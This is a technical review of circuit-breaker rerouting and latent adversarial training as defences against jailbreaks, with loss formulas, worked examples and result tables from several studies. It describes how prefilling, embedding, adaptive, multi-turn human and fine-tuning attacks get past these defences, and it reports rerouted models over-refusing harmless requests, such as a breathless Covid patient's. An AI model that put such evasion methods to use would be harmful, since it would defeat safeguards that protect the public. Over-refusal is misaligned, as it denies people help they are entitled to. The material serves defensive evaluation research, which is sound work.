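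Zou and colleagues also trained separate versions of Llama-3 on one category of harm at a time. Each version resisted attacks best in its own category. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over well to the others, more so than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. This fits poorly with the premise that all harmful answers share a single representation, which would make any category about as good to train on as any other. The choice of category mattered less on Mistral-7B, the second model they tested.

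### The rerouting and retain losses

The procedure runs two copies of the model on the same text. One is frozen and supplies the old activation h_old for each token. The other is in training and supplies the new activation h_new. On the circuit breaker set, the loss is the positive part of the cosine between them:

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)), where cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose the old activation is (3, 4) and the new one is (4, 3). Both have length 5, and their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so the loss is 24/25 = 0.96. The two numbers have changed places, but the direction has hardly changed. If the new activation is instead (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the loss is 0. The vector (−3, −4) has a cosine of −1 with the original, but its loss is also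 0 because the loss keeps only the positive part of the cosine. Training therefore stops pushing the new activation away once it is perpendicular to the old one.

On the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two activations:

L_retain = ‖h_old − h_new‖

If training moves an activation from (1, 2) to (1.3, 1.6), the loss is the distance between them, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Distance is a stricter measure than the cosine because it penalises changes in length as well as direction. For example, (30, 40) has a cosine of 1 with (3, 4) but is a distance of 45 from it. The rerouting loss uses the cosine, so it doesn't constrain the length of harmful activations, and Zou and colleagues found that they often became much longer.

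The total loss at step t of T is

L = c_s L_reroute + c_r L_retain, with c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

For Llama-3, α was 10 and T was 150. The weight on rerouting starts at almost 10 and falls steadily to 5, while the weight on retaining rises from almost 0 to 5. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, so the losses of 0.96 and 0.5 from the examples above would give a total of 7.2 + 1.25 = 8.45. Starting with a tiny retain weight does little harm because the two copies are identical at first, which makes the retain loss zero. The two losses may still influence training unequally when their weights are equal at the end, because the rerouting loss can never exceed 1, while the retain loss is a distance between vectors of several thousand numbers and has no upper limit.

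Zou and colleagues computed the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and put LoRA adapters in every linear layer from layer 0 through layer 20. They applied the loss to the user's text as well as the model's answer. For Mistral they set α to 5 and otherwise used the same settings. Training took 20 minutes on a single GPU.

They also tried several targets based on random vectors, including the one from RMU, the unlearning method that Sheshadri and colleagues combined with LAT. Training with the RMU loss did not converge on Llama-3. On Mistral, it converged and cut average attack success to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for the cosine loss, but the MT-Bench score fell to 7.1 out of 10, compared with 7.5 for the cosine loss. The cosine loss was therefore not always the most robust choice, but it trained reliably and reduced general performance less.

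Harmful information can remain in a model's activations even when the rerouting loss is low. Suppose training gave every harmful activation a quarter-turn, so that (3, 4) became (4, −3) and (4, 3) became (3, −4). The loss would be zero for both. Yet the cosine between the two new vectors is 0.96, the same as between the two old ones, so the turn preserves everything that distinguished one harmful activation from another. The model would stop working on harmful text only because its last 11 layers, which have no adapters, still depend on the old directions. Real training may produce a less tidy change, but the objective permits a quarter-turn. Zou and colleagues claim that the method removes a model's ability to produce harmful output, but the loss does not enforce this.

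### What happens during a harmful answer

Zou and colleagues gave models with circuit breakers the opening words of a harmful answer and compared their activations with those of the original models, token by token. The activations changed little at layer 5, which is below the layers that the loss targets. From layer 10 upward, their cosine similarity to the original activations dropped sharply while the model was still processing the supplied opening. When the opening was slightly altered, Mistral's circuit breaker took effect only after the model had started generating text. Zou and colleagues describe this later timing as common under attack, with the model beginning a harmful answer and then lapsing into meaningless text before it reveals anything useful.

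Unlike a monitor, rerouting therefore produces no score, has no threshold and alerts nobody. The operator of a hosted model would see a user receiving gibberish and have to work out separately that the user had asked for something dangerous. The researchers had to add a second test to count these failures. They searched for typical refusal phrases, as they did with the other models, and also measured perplexity, which is high when text is so unpredictable that it is probably nonsense.

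Zou and colleagues suggest adding a probe to detect the change in activations, which is abrupt enough that the probe could stop the model and tell the user that the request was flagged as harmful. They did not build such a probe, and how well probes work on rerouted models is a separate question.

### Rerouting compared with a probe

The paper directly compares rerouting a model with only monitoring it. Zou and colleagues trained probes on the same two datasets, using the original models' activations at layer 16 for Mistral and the final layer for Llama-3. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network with two hidden layers. Each probe scored every token of the answer, and if it flagged even one, a refusal replaced the answer. The team set the threshold so that each monitored model refused about as many harmless WildChat requests as the rerouted one. The table gives the results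 for Llama-3. TAP is an attack that uses a second language model to refine its prompts.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless WildChat requests refused | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Attack success: direct request | 12.4% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 8.3% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| TAP | 17.4% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
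| GCG | 44.5% | 11.6% | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| Embedding attack | 80.4% | 16.8% | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Average | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

Rerouting did better than the probes against every attack on Llama-3. On Mistral, the averages were 19.0% for the linear probe, 14.3% for the neural-network probe and 11.2% for rerouting. The neural-network probe beat rerouting there against hand-written jailbreaks and the embedding attack. It came surprisingly close to rerouting overall, given that it doesn't change the model's weights.

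The attacks were not aimed at the probe, as Zou and colleagues point out, while the GCG and embedding attacks optimised their inputs against the rerouted model. The comparison therefore favours the probe, and Bailey and colleagues later showed that an attacker who targets a probe can do far better. The refusal rate is also very high by commercial standards. Refusing 6.2% of harmless requests instead of 2.2% adds 4 refusals per 100, about forty times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed their classifiers on WildChat. At a threshold strict enough to meet that rate, the probes here would have caught less. Rerouting has no threshold to adjust, so a developer who wants fewer refusals has to train the model again.

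### The results of 2024

Zou and colleagues tested two small open models with ten kinds of input, from plain harmful requests to attacks on embeddings and activations. The table gives their main results. R2D2 is the adversarially trained Mistral model mentioned earlier. Cygnet is a version of Llama-3 that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. It comes from Gray Swan AI, where several of the researchers worked. The activation attack adds a vector to the model's activations to suppress refusal.

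| | Mistral-7B, original | R2D2 | Mistral-7B, rerouted | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, rerouted | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 |
| MMLU | 59.1% | 61.3% | 58.9% | 65.6% | 65.0% | 65.6% |
| Attack success: direct request | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% | 0% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
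| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Activation attack | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% | 0% |
| Average of all ten | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

Rerouting reduced the average attack success rate by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama-3. The prefilling result is probably the most informative. Ordinary refusal training mostly affects how an answer begins, so an attacker can get past it by supplying the beginning. Rerouting affects the activations on harmful text wherever it appears in the answer. It reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama-3 from 84.9% to 3.3%. R2D2 resisted GCG, the attack it had trained on, but did poorly against most others. Its low MT-Bench score is a less reliable comparison because R2D2 learned only by imitating example answers and started from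 a different model.

Circuit breakers lowered scores on standard tests only slightly. Accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell from 78.6% to 78.5% on Llama-3 and rose slightly on Mistral. The largest drop was on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, where Mistral lost 2.2 points and Llama-3 lost 1.8. Neither model's average over six tests fell by more than half a point.

The same method worked on a model that accepts images. Images are a good test because pixel values, like activations, are continuous and so easier to attack than words. Zou and colleagues applied rerouting to the language part of LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B and left the part that processes images unchanged. They collected 133 harmful pairs of images and requests, and optimised each image over 1,000 steps, changing no pixel value by more than about an eighth of its range. With the optimised images, the original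 model complied with 91.0% of the requests. Adding a prompt that told it to refuse harmful requests cut compliance on unaltered images from 77.4% to 12.0% but did not help against optimised ones, where compliance was 96.2%. With rerouting, compliance was 2.3% on unaltered images and 14.3% on optimised ones, where it ranged from 0% for hate speech and malware to 22.9% for illegal activity. Rerouting lowered the score on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, from 34.7% to 34.2%.

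To test agents, which act by calling software functions, the team wrote 100 requests for harmful actions such as sending a fraudulent email. Llama-3 made the harmful call in 58% of cases, and in 82% when the team forced its answer to begin with the function's name. Rerouting lowered these rates to 8% and 14%, while a safety prompt lowered them only to 29% and 78%. On a general test of function calling, the rerouted model scored 76.0, slightly above the original's 74.8.

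### What stronger attacks found

Zou and colleagues defined their aim fairly narrowly, as stopping a model in single-turn conversations from producing content it should never produce. They included the embedding attack to represent the worst an attacker could do, and called it an unrealistically strong threat model. But they also described the method as attack-agnostic and reported that it withstood powerful attacks that were not used in training. Later tests have mostly contradicted that broader claim.

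The embedding result was the first that outside researchers broke. In July 2024, they raised the attack success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3 without using more compute, and to 100% on both when they sampled several answers per attack. The 100% figures use a more lenient count than the original paper did, so 57.2% and 51.7% are the fairer comparison with it. But the lenient count is the right one for dangerous instructions, since an attacker who can ask repeatedly needs only one good answer.

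Zou and colleagues' remark about unrealistic threat models partly answers this, but it does not address the results from text-only attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with attacks that adapt to each one. An automated attacker with access to the model's output probabilities reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench, using 32 sessions of five attempts per request. The researchers checked their attacks by hand to rule out any that had only fooled the automatic grader.

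Nasr and colleagues class circuit breakers with defences that train on known attacks, and attribute the failure to the usual weakness of such training, its inability to generalise to attacks outside the training set. That description doesn't fit well, because the circuit breaker set contains harmful text but no optimised attacks, although Zou and colleagues did choose their settings by testing on a fixed set of attacks from HarmBench. A better explanation is that the training involves no adversary. It moves the activations that ordinary harmful text produces, but the objective doesn't cover harmful answers that the model reaches through other activations. On either explanation, the 100% figure counts heavily against the premise that all attacks depend on the same representation.

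Human testers did well even without access to probabilities. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that experienced testers using only a chat window obtained harmful answers from Cygnet for 70.4% of 240 HarmBench requests, with up to three people spending at most 30 minutes each on a request. Zou and colleagues had reported 0% for every text attack on Cygnet. The two figures measure different things, because Zou and colleagues had single-turn attacks in mind and most of the human testers' successes took more than one turn. But real users also hold long conversations, so a developer should give the human result more weight.

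Li and colleagues also found that human attackers succeeded more often against Cygnet than against the model with rerouting alone, even though Cygnet resisted automated attacks better. A ranking based on automated attacks may therefore be wrong about which of two defended models is safer in use.

### Refusals on harmless requests

Rerouting also made models refuse more harmless requests, which qualifies the claim that it has almost no side effects. Zou and colleagues tested 500 harmless English requests from WildChat and found that the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3. They noted that these rates were still well below the 10.6% for R2D2 and the 20.6% for the commercial model Claude 3 Opus.

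Confirm Labs, a research group, tested the rerouted Llama-3 within days of its release and published the results in a 2024 blog post, *Breaking Circuit Breakers*. Rerouting raised the model's refusal rate from 4% to 38.5% on a sample from OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. The post also reports successful attacks on the model, though part of that evidence comes from a single example.

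Claude 3 Opus refused far more often than the rerouted model on WildChat but far less often on OR-Bench, where its refusal rate was 9%. To find out why, the post's author read 200 WildChat conversations. The original Llama-3 refused 5.5% of them, the rerouted model 9% and Claude 3 Opus 20%, close to what Zou and colleagues had found. But many of Claude's refusals had little to do with danger. For example, it declined to write fan fiction about copyrighted characters, or asked for clarification, which the grader counted as a refusal. WildChat therefore makes the rerouted model look more permissive than Claude, even though the rerouted model is much more likely to refuse harmless requests that mention harmful subjects.

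The LessWrong discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* includes examples of this problem. The rerouted model refused to help someone with Covid who could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". When a user mentioned that a neighbour dealt drugs and liked guns, the original Llama-3 expressed sympathy and the rerouted model refused. The post's author took this as a sign that the model had shifted toward reacting to particular words instead of judging the whole request. Another participant replied that this could not be the full explanation, since the model also refused harmful requests that contained no alarming words and harmful requests in French.

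The training procedure may explain the shift. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to the user's text as well as the answer, so the activations on a word such as "drugs" moved whenever it appeared in a harmful request. The model has to learn from the retain set that the same word is harmless elsewhere. UltraChat probably contains few borderline requests. XSTest consists of them, but it was evidently not enough. If this is right, adding borderline examples to the retain set should reduce over-refusal, though it might also reduce robustness.

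One commenter questioned whether such refusals are a flaw at all. A user who asks how to install Python without unauthorised access has phrased the request oddly, and a refusal does little harm. The post's author answered that where a developer draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests is a separate question from how hard it is to push the model across it. Moving the line is the easiest way to make attacks fail, because a model that refuses more of everything also refuses more attacks. This must explain some of the improvement in the 2024 results, but not all of it, since rerouting still did better on average when the probe comparison held WildChat refusals equal. However, the comparison did not hold refusals equal on prompts like those in OR-Bench, where the rerouted model performs worst.

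Gibberish makes over-refusal worse for users. One tester working with Li and colleagues reported that a single gibberish answer from the rerouted model spoiled the rest of the conversation, and the only remedy was to start again or go back to an earlier point. Cygnet recovered better, although another tester found simple, harmless subjects that it would not discuss.

### Where circuit breakers still help

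None of these tests contradicts the results for weaker attacks. Someone who pastes in a known jailbreak, or runs a standard attack without adapting it, is much less likely to succeed against a rerouted model than against the original. In the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, its author called the method a major step forward despite the post's title, and said it generalised better than most defences. Another participant argued that a defence should be measured by how much extra work it creates for an attacker, and that needing four times as many runs would be a strong result. By that measure circuit breakers have some value, though the human tests suggest that the extra work is modest. Successful attacks took testers an average of 13.9 minutes on the rerouted model and 16.5 minutes on Cygnet.

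Keeping the model closed rules out attacks on embeddings and activations. If the service also hides output probabilities, it rules out the attack by Nasr and colleagues in the form they ran it. A patient person can still get past the defence through a chat window. Open-weight models are harder to protect. According to the post, it is trivially easy to get harmful output from an open model by fine-tuning it, and research on defences of this kind is mostly relevant to models behind an interface.

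The later evaluations tested only text conversations, so the 2024 image and agent results of 14.3% and 14% have not been checked against comparable attacks. They come from the same method and the same kind of fixed test as the text results, so a developer should expect an adaptive attacker to do considerably better.

Circuit breakers are most defensible as one layer among several. Zou and colleagues suggest combining rerouting with probes, which adds little computation because a rerouted model runs at the same speed as the original. When used to confine a chatbot to permitted subjects, circuit breakers performed well if the training data covered few kinds of unwanted request, and applying them together with ordinary fine-tuning often gave the benefits of both. However, a probe would add little if it missed the same attacks that get past rerouting, as with model B in the earlier example.

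## Rerouting and latent adversarial training under the same tests

Most of the favourable results for LAT and circuit breakers come from the teams that developed them, and each team used its own attacks, graders and models, so comparing the results is risky. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) cites a review of defences against fine-tuning, which found that developers often report resistance to thousands of training steps, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most. A few studies avoid this problem by running the same tests on several defences.

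### Eight ways to remove biology knowledge

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares eight unlearning methods meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge from the 2024 model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Three of them are representation rerouting, RMU, and RMU with LAT. Of the other five, gradient difference raises the model's loss on hazardous text, RepNoise pushes the model's activations on that text toward random noise, and ELM trains the model to write as if it knew nothing about the subject. PB&J removes directions in the activations that matter for hazardous text, and TAR trains against simulated fine-tuning. Each method used the same 1,600 hazardous passages. The team saved eight checkpoints per method and added one public TAR model, for a total of 65 models.

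They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt. The other six, which they call tampering attacks, need access to the model's internals: one perturbs embeddings, one perturbs activations, one prunes weights and three fine-tune the model. Each attack had to work on all the test questions at once. An attack fitted to a single multiple-choice question could make even a model with no knowledge of biology choose the right letter, so its success would be weak evidence that the knowledge remained.

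To rank the methods, the team computed an unlearning score:

score = (fall in biology accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original biology accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

General ability is a weighted average of MT-Bench (half), MMLU (a quarter) and AGIEval, a set of questions from human exams (a quarter). A model scores 1 if its biology accuracy falls to 0.25, the level of guessing, and its general ability doesn't drop. Rerouting cut biology accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by 0.01, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.96.

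| Method | Biology accuracy | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | AGIEval | MT-Bench (out of 1) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 41% | 0.78 | 0 |
| Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 44% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% | 37% | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 63% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.85 |
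| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 42% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 59% | 37% | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 60% | 39% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 32% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 31% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Rerouting ranked first, but the score uses only biology accuracy before any attack. It therefore measures how cleanly each method suppresses the knowledge, not how hard the knowledge is to recover. After the best tampering attack, the rerouted model answered 66% of the questions correctly, against 57% for plain RMU. Only TAR's accuracy stayed low, but judging by its MT-Bench score, that model could barely write.

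Adding LAT to RMU made unlearning slightly worse, although Sheshadri and colleagues had found that LAT helped RMU. Accuracy on the knowledge meant to be removed was higher with LAT than without it before any attack, after the best prompt attack and after the best tampering attack. General ability was also slightly higher. The prompt and tampering attacks raised accuracy by 7 and 32 points with LAT and by 8 and 31 points without it, so most of the gap was present before the attacks. The team tuned each method separately and picked one checkpoint per method by unlearning score, and another choice might have given LAT a better result. Still, developers shouldn't assume that LAT adds robustness to every method it is combined with.

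One training step restored more than 25 points of biology accuracy for six of the eight methods. Within 50 steps, training restored more than 30 points for every method that had preserved general ability. Most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights, as in the relearning test by Sheshadri and colleagues.

### Why tampering can reveal what prompts miss

Che and colleagues argue that these tests are useful even for a hosted model, which customers cannot tamper with. Their reasoning is the same as that of engineers who design buildings for loads well above those they expect.

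For embeddings, part of the argument is a matter of logic, since every prompt is also a sequence of embeddings:

worst result over all prompts ≤ worst result over all embeddings

But a tester sees neither of these numbers, only the worst result that a search found. Suppose a search over prompts gets harmful answers to 10% of requests, the best possible prompts would get 40%, and the best possible embeddings would get 90%. If a search over embeddings reaches 60%, it has exposed a danger that the prompt search missed. If it stops at 25%, it understates what prompts can do, as the prompt search did. An embedding test therefore gives a true upper bound only if the search is close to exhaustive and can use any embedding. The search by Che and colleagues kept its perturbations within a norm bound and applied them only to a fixed introductory line, so it excluded many possible prompts.

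The logic doesn't apply to changes in the weights, because a fine-tuned model is a different model. The argument for testing with fine-tuning is looser. If a little training brings the knowledge back, the knowledge is still present, and some prompt may be able to reach it too. Only experiments can show whether fine-tuning achieves more than prompts do.

The better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The team also used a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had developed and kept from the researchers who trained the models. Fine-tuning matched or exceeded it on 60 of the 65 models. On the rerouted model, the best prompt attack raised accuracy by only 2 points, which alone would suggest that the knowledge was gone, but fine-tuning raised it by 40 points.

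A developer can use tampering results to tell which of two models is more vulnerable to prompts only if those results correlate with results under prompt attacks, even if they give a cautious upper estimate. Perturbing embeddings or activations, pruning, and fine-tuning on harmless text all gave results that correlated with those of the five prompt attacks. Correlations with the institute's attack were weaker, and only pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text still showed a clear one. This is disappointing for representation-level attacks, since the main reason to run them on a hosted model is to predict unfamiliar attacks.

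Tampering results helped somewhat in predicting how models fare under prompt attacks. When Che and colleagues used four other tests to predict each model's worst result under prompt attacks, allowing tampering tests among the four improved the fit from 0.77 to 0.83. It did not improve predictions of the average result, because the prompt attacks were similar enough to predict one another well. All these figures are probably less reliable than they look, because the 65 models are mostly successive checkpoints of eight training runs. For that reason, Che and colleagues do not treat their p-values as formal tests.

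### Where the inference fails

The prediction became much weaker when the subject matter of the test changed. After the team controlled for each model's ordinary biology accuracy, most tampering results did little to predict performance on the UK AI Security Institute's own evaluation of hazardous biology. Tampering tests on one set of questions can therefore help predict the results of other attacks on those questions, but not necessarily performance on other tasks.

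Che and colleagues also tested nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for refusal of harmful requests, including the released circuit-breaker and targeted LAT models. Fine-tuning did better than the best single-turn prompt attack on all but one, a model that its developer had trained to comply with everything. They found no clear correlation between tampering and prompt results, though nine models are too few to rule one out.

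The most important failure for circuit breakers involves long conversations. Haize Labs, a company that tests AI systems, supplied a proprietary multi-turn attack. Models that were vulnerable to tampering also tended to be vulnerable to this attack, but tampering generally did not succeed more often than the attack did, so its success rate no longer served as a cautious upper estimate. The tampering tests used single-turn requests, so they cannot bound how well attacks work over a conversation.

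Hossain and colleagues later tested the released circuit-breaker and LAT models, along with three other defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against a stronger set of tampering attacks. They tried 40 settings for each fine-tuning attack and discarded any result that lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%. They graded answers with StrongREJECT, which scores harmfulness from 0 to 1. All 21 models, defended or not, exceeded 0.74 under the worst attack. After malicious tampering, the circuit-breaker and LAT models refused roughly 9% to 13% of harmful requests, and the undefended model refused 10%. TAR still refused 38%, but even before tampering it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

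Neither rerouting nor LAT measurably protected refusals against someone who can fine-tune the model. An embedding attack in the same study did comparatively little to models of this size. However, the team tried only one setting for it because searching for the best one would have taken too much computation, and outside researchers had already broken rerouted models with embedding attacks in 2024. Stephen Casper, who worked on both of the main LAT papers and on the tampering study, says in his talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* that LAT helped but did not solve the problem as he had hoped.

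### Four models and twelve jailbreaks

All of these comparisons of rerouting with LAT use one base model. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, by Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), tests four models, all released in 2024, and applies both training methods to each. The paper mainly presents a new defence, CC-Delta, which uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. CC-Delta finds the features that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, and shifts them back while the model runs.

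The paper compares CC-Delta with two methods that steer ordinary activations. CAA adds a fixed vector, and LinearAcT rescales and shifts each activation value separately. The paper also compares CC-Delta with a self-reminder, which is a prompt telling the model to behave responsibly, and with OpenAI's moderation service, which can filter the user's prompts or the model's answers.

The team applied 12 known jailbreaks to 808 harmful requests and used half of the results for testing. For each defence, the table shows the average StrongREJECT score, rescaled to 0–100 (lower is safer), and utility, which is the average of MMLU, IFEval (a test of following precise instructions) and a fluency rating. StrongREJECT gives partial credit for vague answers, so this score is not quite an attack success rate. For the steering methods, "mild" is the safest setting that lowers none of the three utility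 measures by more than 10 points, and "full" is the safest setting however much it lowers them.

| Harmfulness / utility | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.1 / 74.2 | 43.8 / 84.4 | 32.5 / 84.2 | 46.7 / 84.7 |
| Circuit breakers | 16.8 / 34.6 | 12.6 / 36.8 | 25.7 / 84.4 | 13.8 / 50.7 |
| LAT | 8.7 / 65.5 | 0.7 / 60.8 | 0.2 / 35.9 | 20.5 / 83.1 |
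| CC-Delta, mild | 36.7 / 70.7 | 29.5 / 80.5 | 25.9 / 80.3 | 29.6 / 79.5 |
| CC-Delta, full | 0.4 / 32.4 | 1.1 / 21.9 | 0.7 / 31.2 | 0.8 / 36.5 |
| CAA, mild | 39.6 / 70.5 | 29.9 / 80.7 | 32.6 / 84.2 | 42.7 / 80.8 |
| CAA, full | 0.7 / 18.1 | 0.7 / 23.6 | 2.4 / 34.9 | 2.5 / 35.7 |
| LinearAcT, mild | 43.8 / 72.5 | 39.1 / 82.5 | not reported | 31.2 / 81.6 |
| LinearAcT, full | 2.4 / 24.2 | 1.4 / 15.5 | 1.2 / 17.4 | 0.6 / 14.7 |
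| Self-reminder | 39.9 / 74.8 | 36.2 / 84.2 | 22.7 / 84.2 | 35.9 / 85.1 |
| Moderation of prompts | 17.8 / 74.2 | 15.7 / 84.4 | 17.5 / 84.2 | 21.1 / 84.7 |
| Moderation of answers | 22.7 / 74.2 | 20.2 / 84.4 | 22.1 / 84.2 | 28.4 / 84.7 |

With circuit breakers, Qwen evidently still worked on ordinary tasks. Its IFEval score fell only from 80.2 to 77.0 and its MMLU score from 74.3 to 73.1. Its fluency rating fell from 99.8 to 1.9, but that rating covers only answers to harmful requests, where a rerouted model is supposed to produce gibberish. It therefore seems unfair for Assogba and colleagues to conclude that circuit breakers generally did worse than every other method because they destroyed fluency.

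Averaging only MMLU and IFEval gives a different ranking:

| Average of MMLU and IFEval | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.3 | 76.7 | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 51.4 | 53.5 | 76.9 | 75.1 |
| LAT | 50.7 | 48.1 | 38.1 | 74.6 |

By this measure, circuit breakers preserved more capability than LAT on every model, by margins that ranged from slight to large. LAT was safer on three of the four models, and circuit breakers were safer on Qwen. Both Gemma models lost about 20 points or more on IFEval under either defence. LAT cut Llama's IFEval score from 84.5 to 17.4, which fits the large loss in mathematics that Le and colleagues measured after LAT and makes the harmfulness score of 0.2 much less impressive.

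The weak result for circuit breakers on Llama is harder to explain. They lowered harmfulness by only about 7 points, and the model still answered harmful requests fluently, so the rerouting may not have worked. The team had already trained for 500 steps because shorter training did not reroute these models well enough. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports an even worse result on 100 GCG prompts, where 65% of answers were safe for a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, compared with 84% for the original model. But that paper misnames LAT and misdescribes how circuit breakers work, so its result deserves little weight.

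LAT's results also varied widely between models, although the team used the same norm bound and number of adversary steps throughout. On Qwen it had almost no side effects and left a harmfulness score of 20.5. A weaker version on Llama might have given a much better balance between reducing harmfulness and limiting side effects. The steering methods can be adjusted after training, so the paper shows each of them at its best for a given level of side effects, while it tests only one trained version of LAT and of circuit breakers per model. However, the two trained defences were trained on about twice as much data as the steering methods.

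All the attacks were prompts, and the 12 jailbreaks did not adapt to the model. The team also ran PAIR, which adapts, but reports its results only for CC-Delta, CAA and the moderation service. Undefended Llama's harmfulness score was 82.7 under PAIR, compared with 32.5 under the fixed jailbreaks, and mild CC-Delta lowered the PAIR score only to 68.0. LAT and circuit breakers would probably also have done worse under PAIR. The team tested over-refusal on OR-Bench and describes the balance between safety and over-refusal as substantially worse for the other defences than for CC-Delta and CAA.

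### Neither study tested a monitor on the defended models

Neither Che and colleagues nor Assogba and colleagues trained a probe on a model with circuit breakers or LAT, or checked whether an existing probe still worked on one. The closest thing to a monitor in either study is the moderation service, which reads text and which the team tested only on undefended models. Filtering prompts left Llama less harmful than circuit breakers did (17.5 against 25.7). The paper lists no loss of utility for the filter because the model is unchanged, but this doesn't count any harmless prompts that the filter would block.

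Measuring a probe's recall on these models would be hard, because recall is calculated from harmful answers and a strong defence leaves few of them. A harmfulness score of 0.2 over the 4,848 test prompts is equivalent to about ten fully harmful answers. If a probe caught eight of them, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Fine-tuning the model would produce plenty of harmful answers, but it would also change the activations, so the probe would no longer be tested on the model that the developer deployed. A fair test would need many successful attacks that don't change the weights.

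## What a probe reads inside the trained models

LAT and rerouting might make a model's activations easier for a monitor to read, although neither method rewards this directly. LAT could strengthen the model's internal signal for harmful requests, because the model has to refuse under every perturbation. Rerouting could produce activations so unusual that they are easy to spot. A few studies have looked inside such models and found that a probe can usually tell harmful content from harmless content on ordinary text. The probe often does worse on attacks that got past the training, which a monitor most needs to catch.

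### Computing a refusal direction

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, April 2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model. One was the standard chat model, which had received supervised safety training on adversarial prompts. The team trained the other two further, one with adversarial perturbations to its embeddings and one with untargeted LAT at the fourth layer, the setting that Casper and colleagues had found best.

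For each version, they recorded the activation at the last token in layer 14 of 32, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

r = mean(h on harmful requests) − mean(h on harmless requests), with r̂ = r / ‖r‖

This is also about the simplest probe there is, since r̂ can serve as the weights w. To test how far refusals depend on the direction, the team subtracted from each activation the part that lies along it:

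h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Ablating the direction r̂ removes an activation's component along it. If r̂ is (1, 0), for example, the activation (4, 3) becomes (0, 3). The researchers ablated r̂ at every layer and every token while the model responded to 520 harmful requests, and counted how often it still refused.

### Concentration under LAT

The team also used singular value decomposition (SVD) to see how much the individual pairs agree, which an average does not show. They subtracted each harmless activation from its paired harmful activation and stacked the differences as the rows of a matrix. SVD finds perpendicular directions, called components, and ranks them by the share of the differences' total squared length that lies along each one. The team calls this share explained variance.

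Suppose two pairs give the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1). The squared lengths add up to 34, and the first coordinate accounts for 32 of that, so the first component's share is 94%. With (4, 3) and (4, −3), its share is 32 out of 50, or 64%. The average difference is (4, 0) in both cases, but the pairs agree more closely in the first case.

| Llama-2-7B | Standard chat model | With embedding perturbations | With LAT |
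|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first component | 49% | 44% | 54% |
| Share of second component | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Refusals after ablating its own direction | 20.4% | 38.1% | 16.9% |
| After ablating the standard model's direction | 20.4% | 24.0% | 25.8% |
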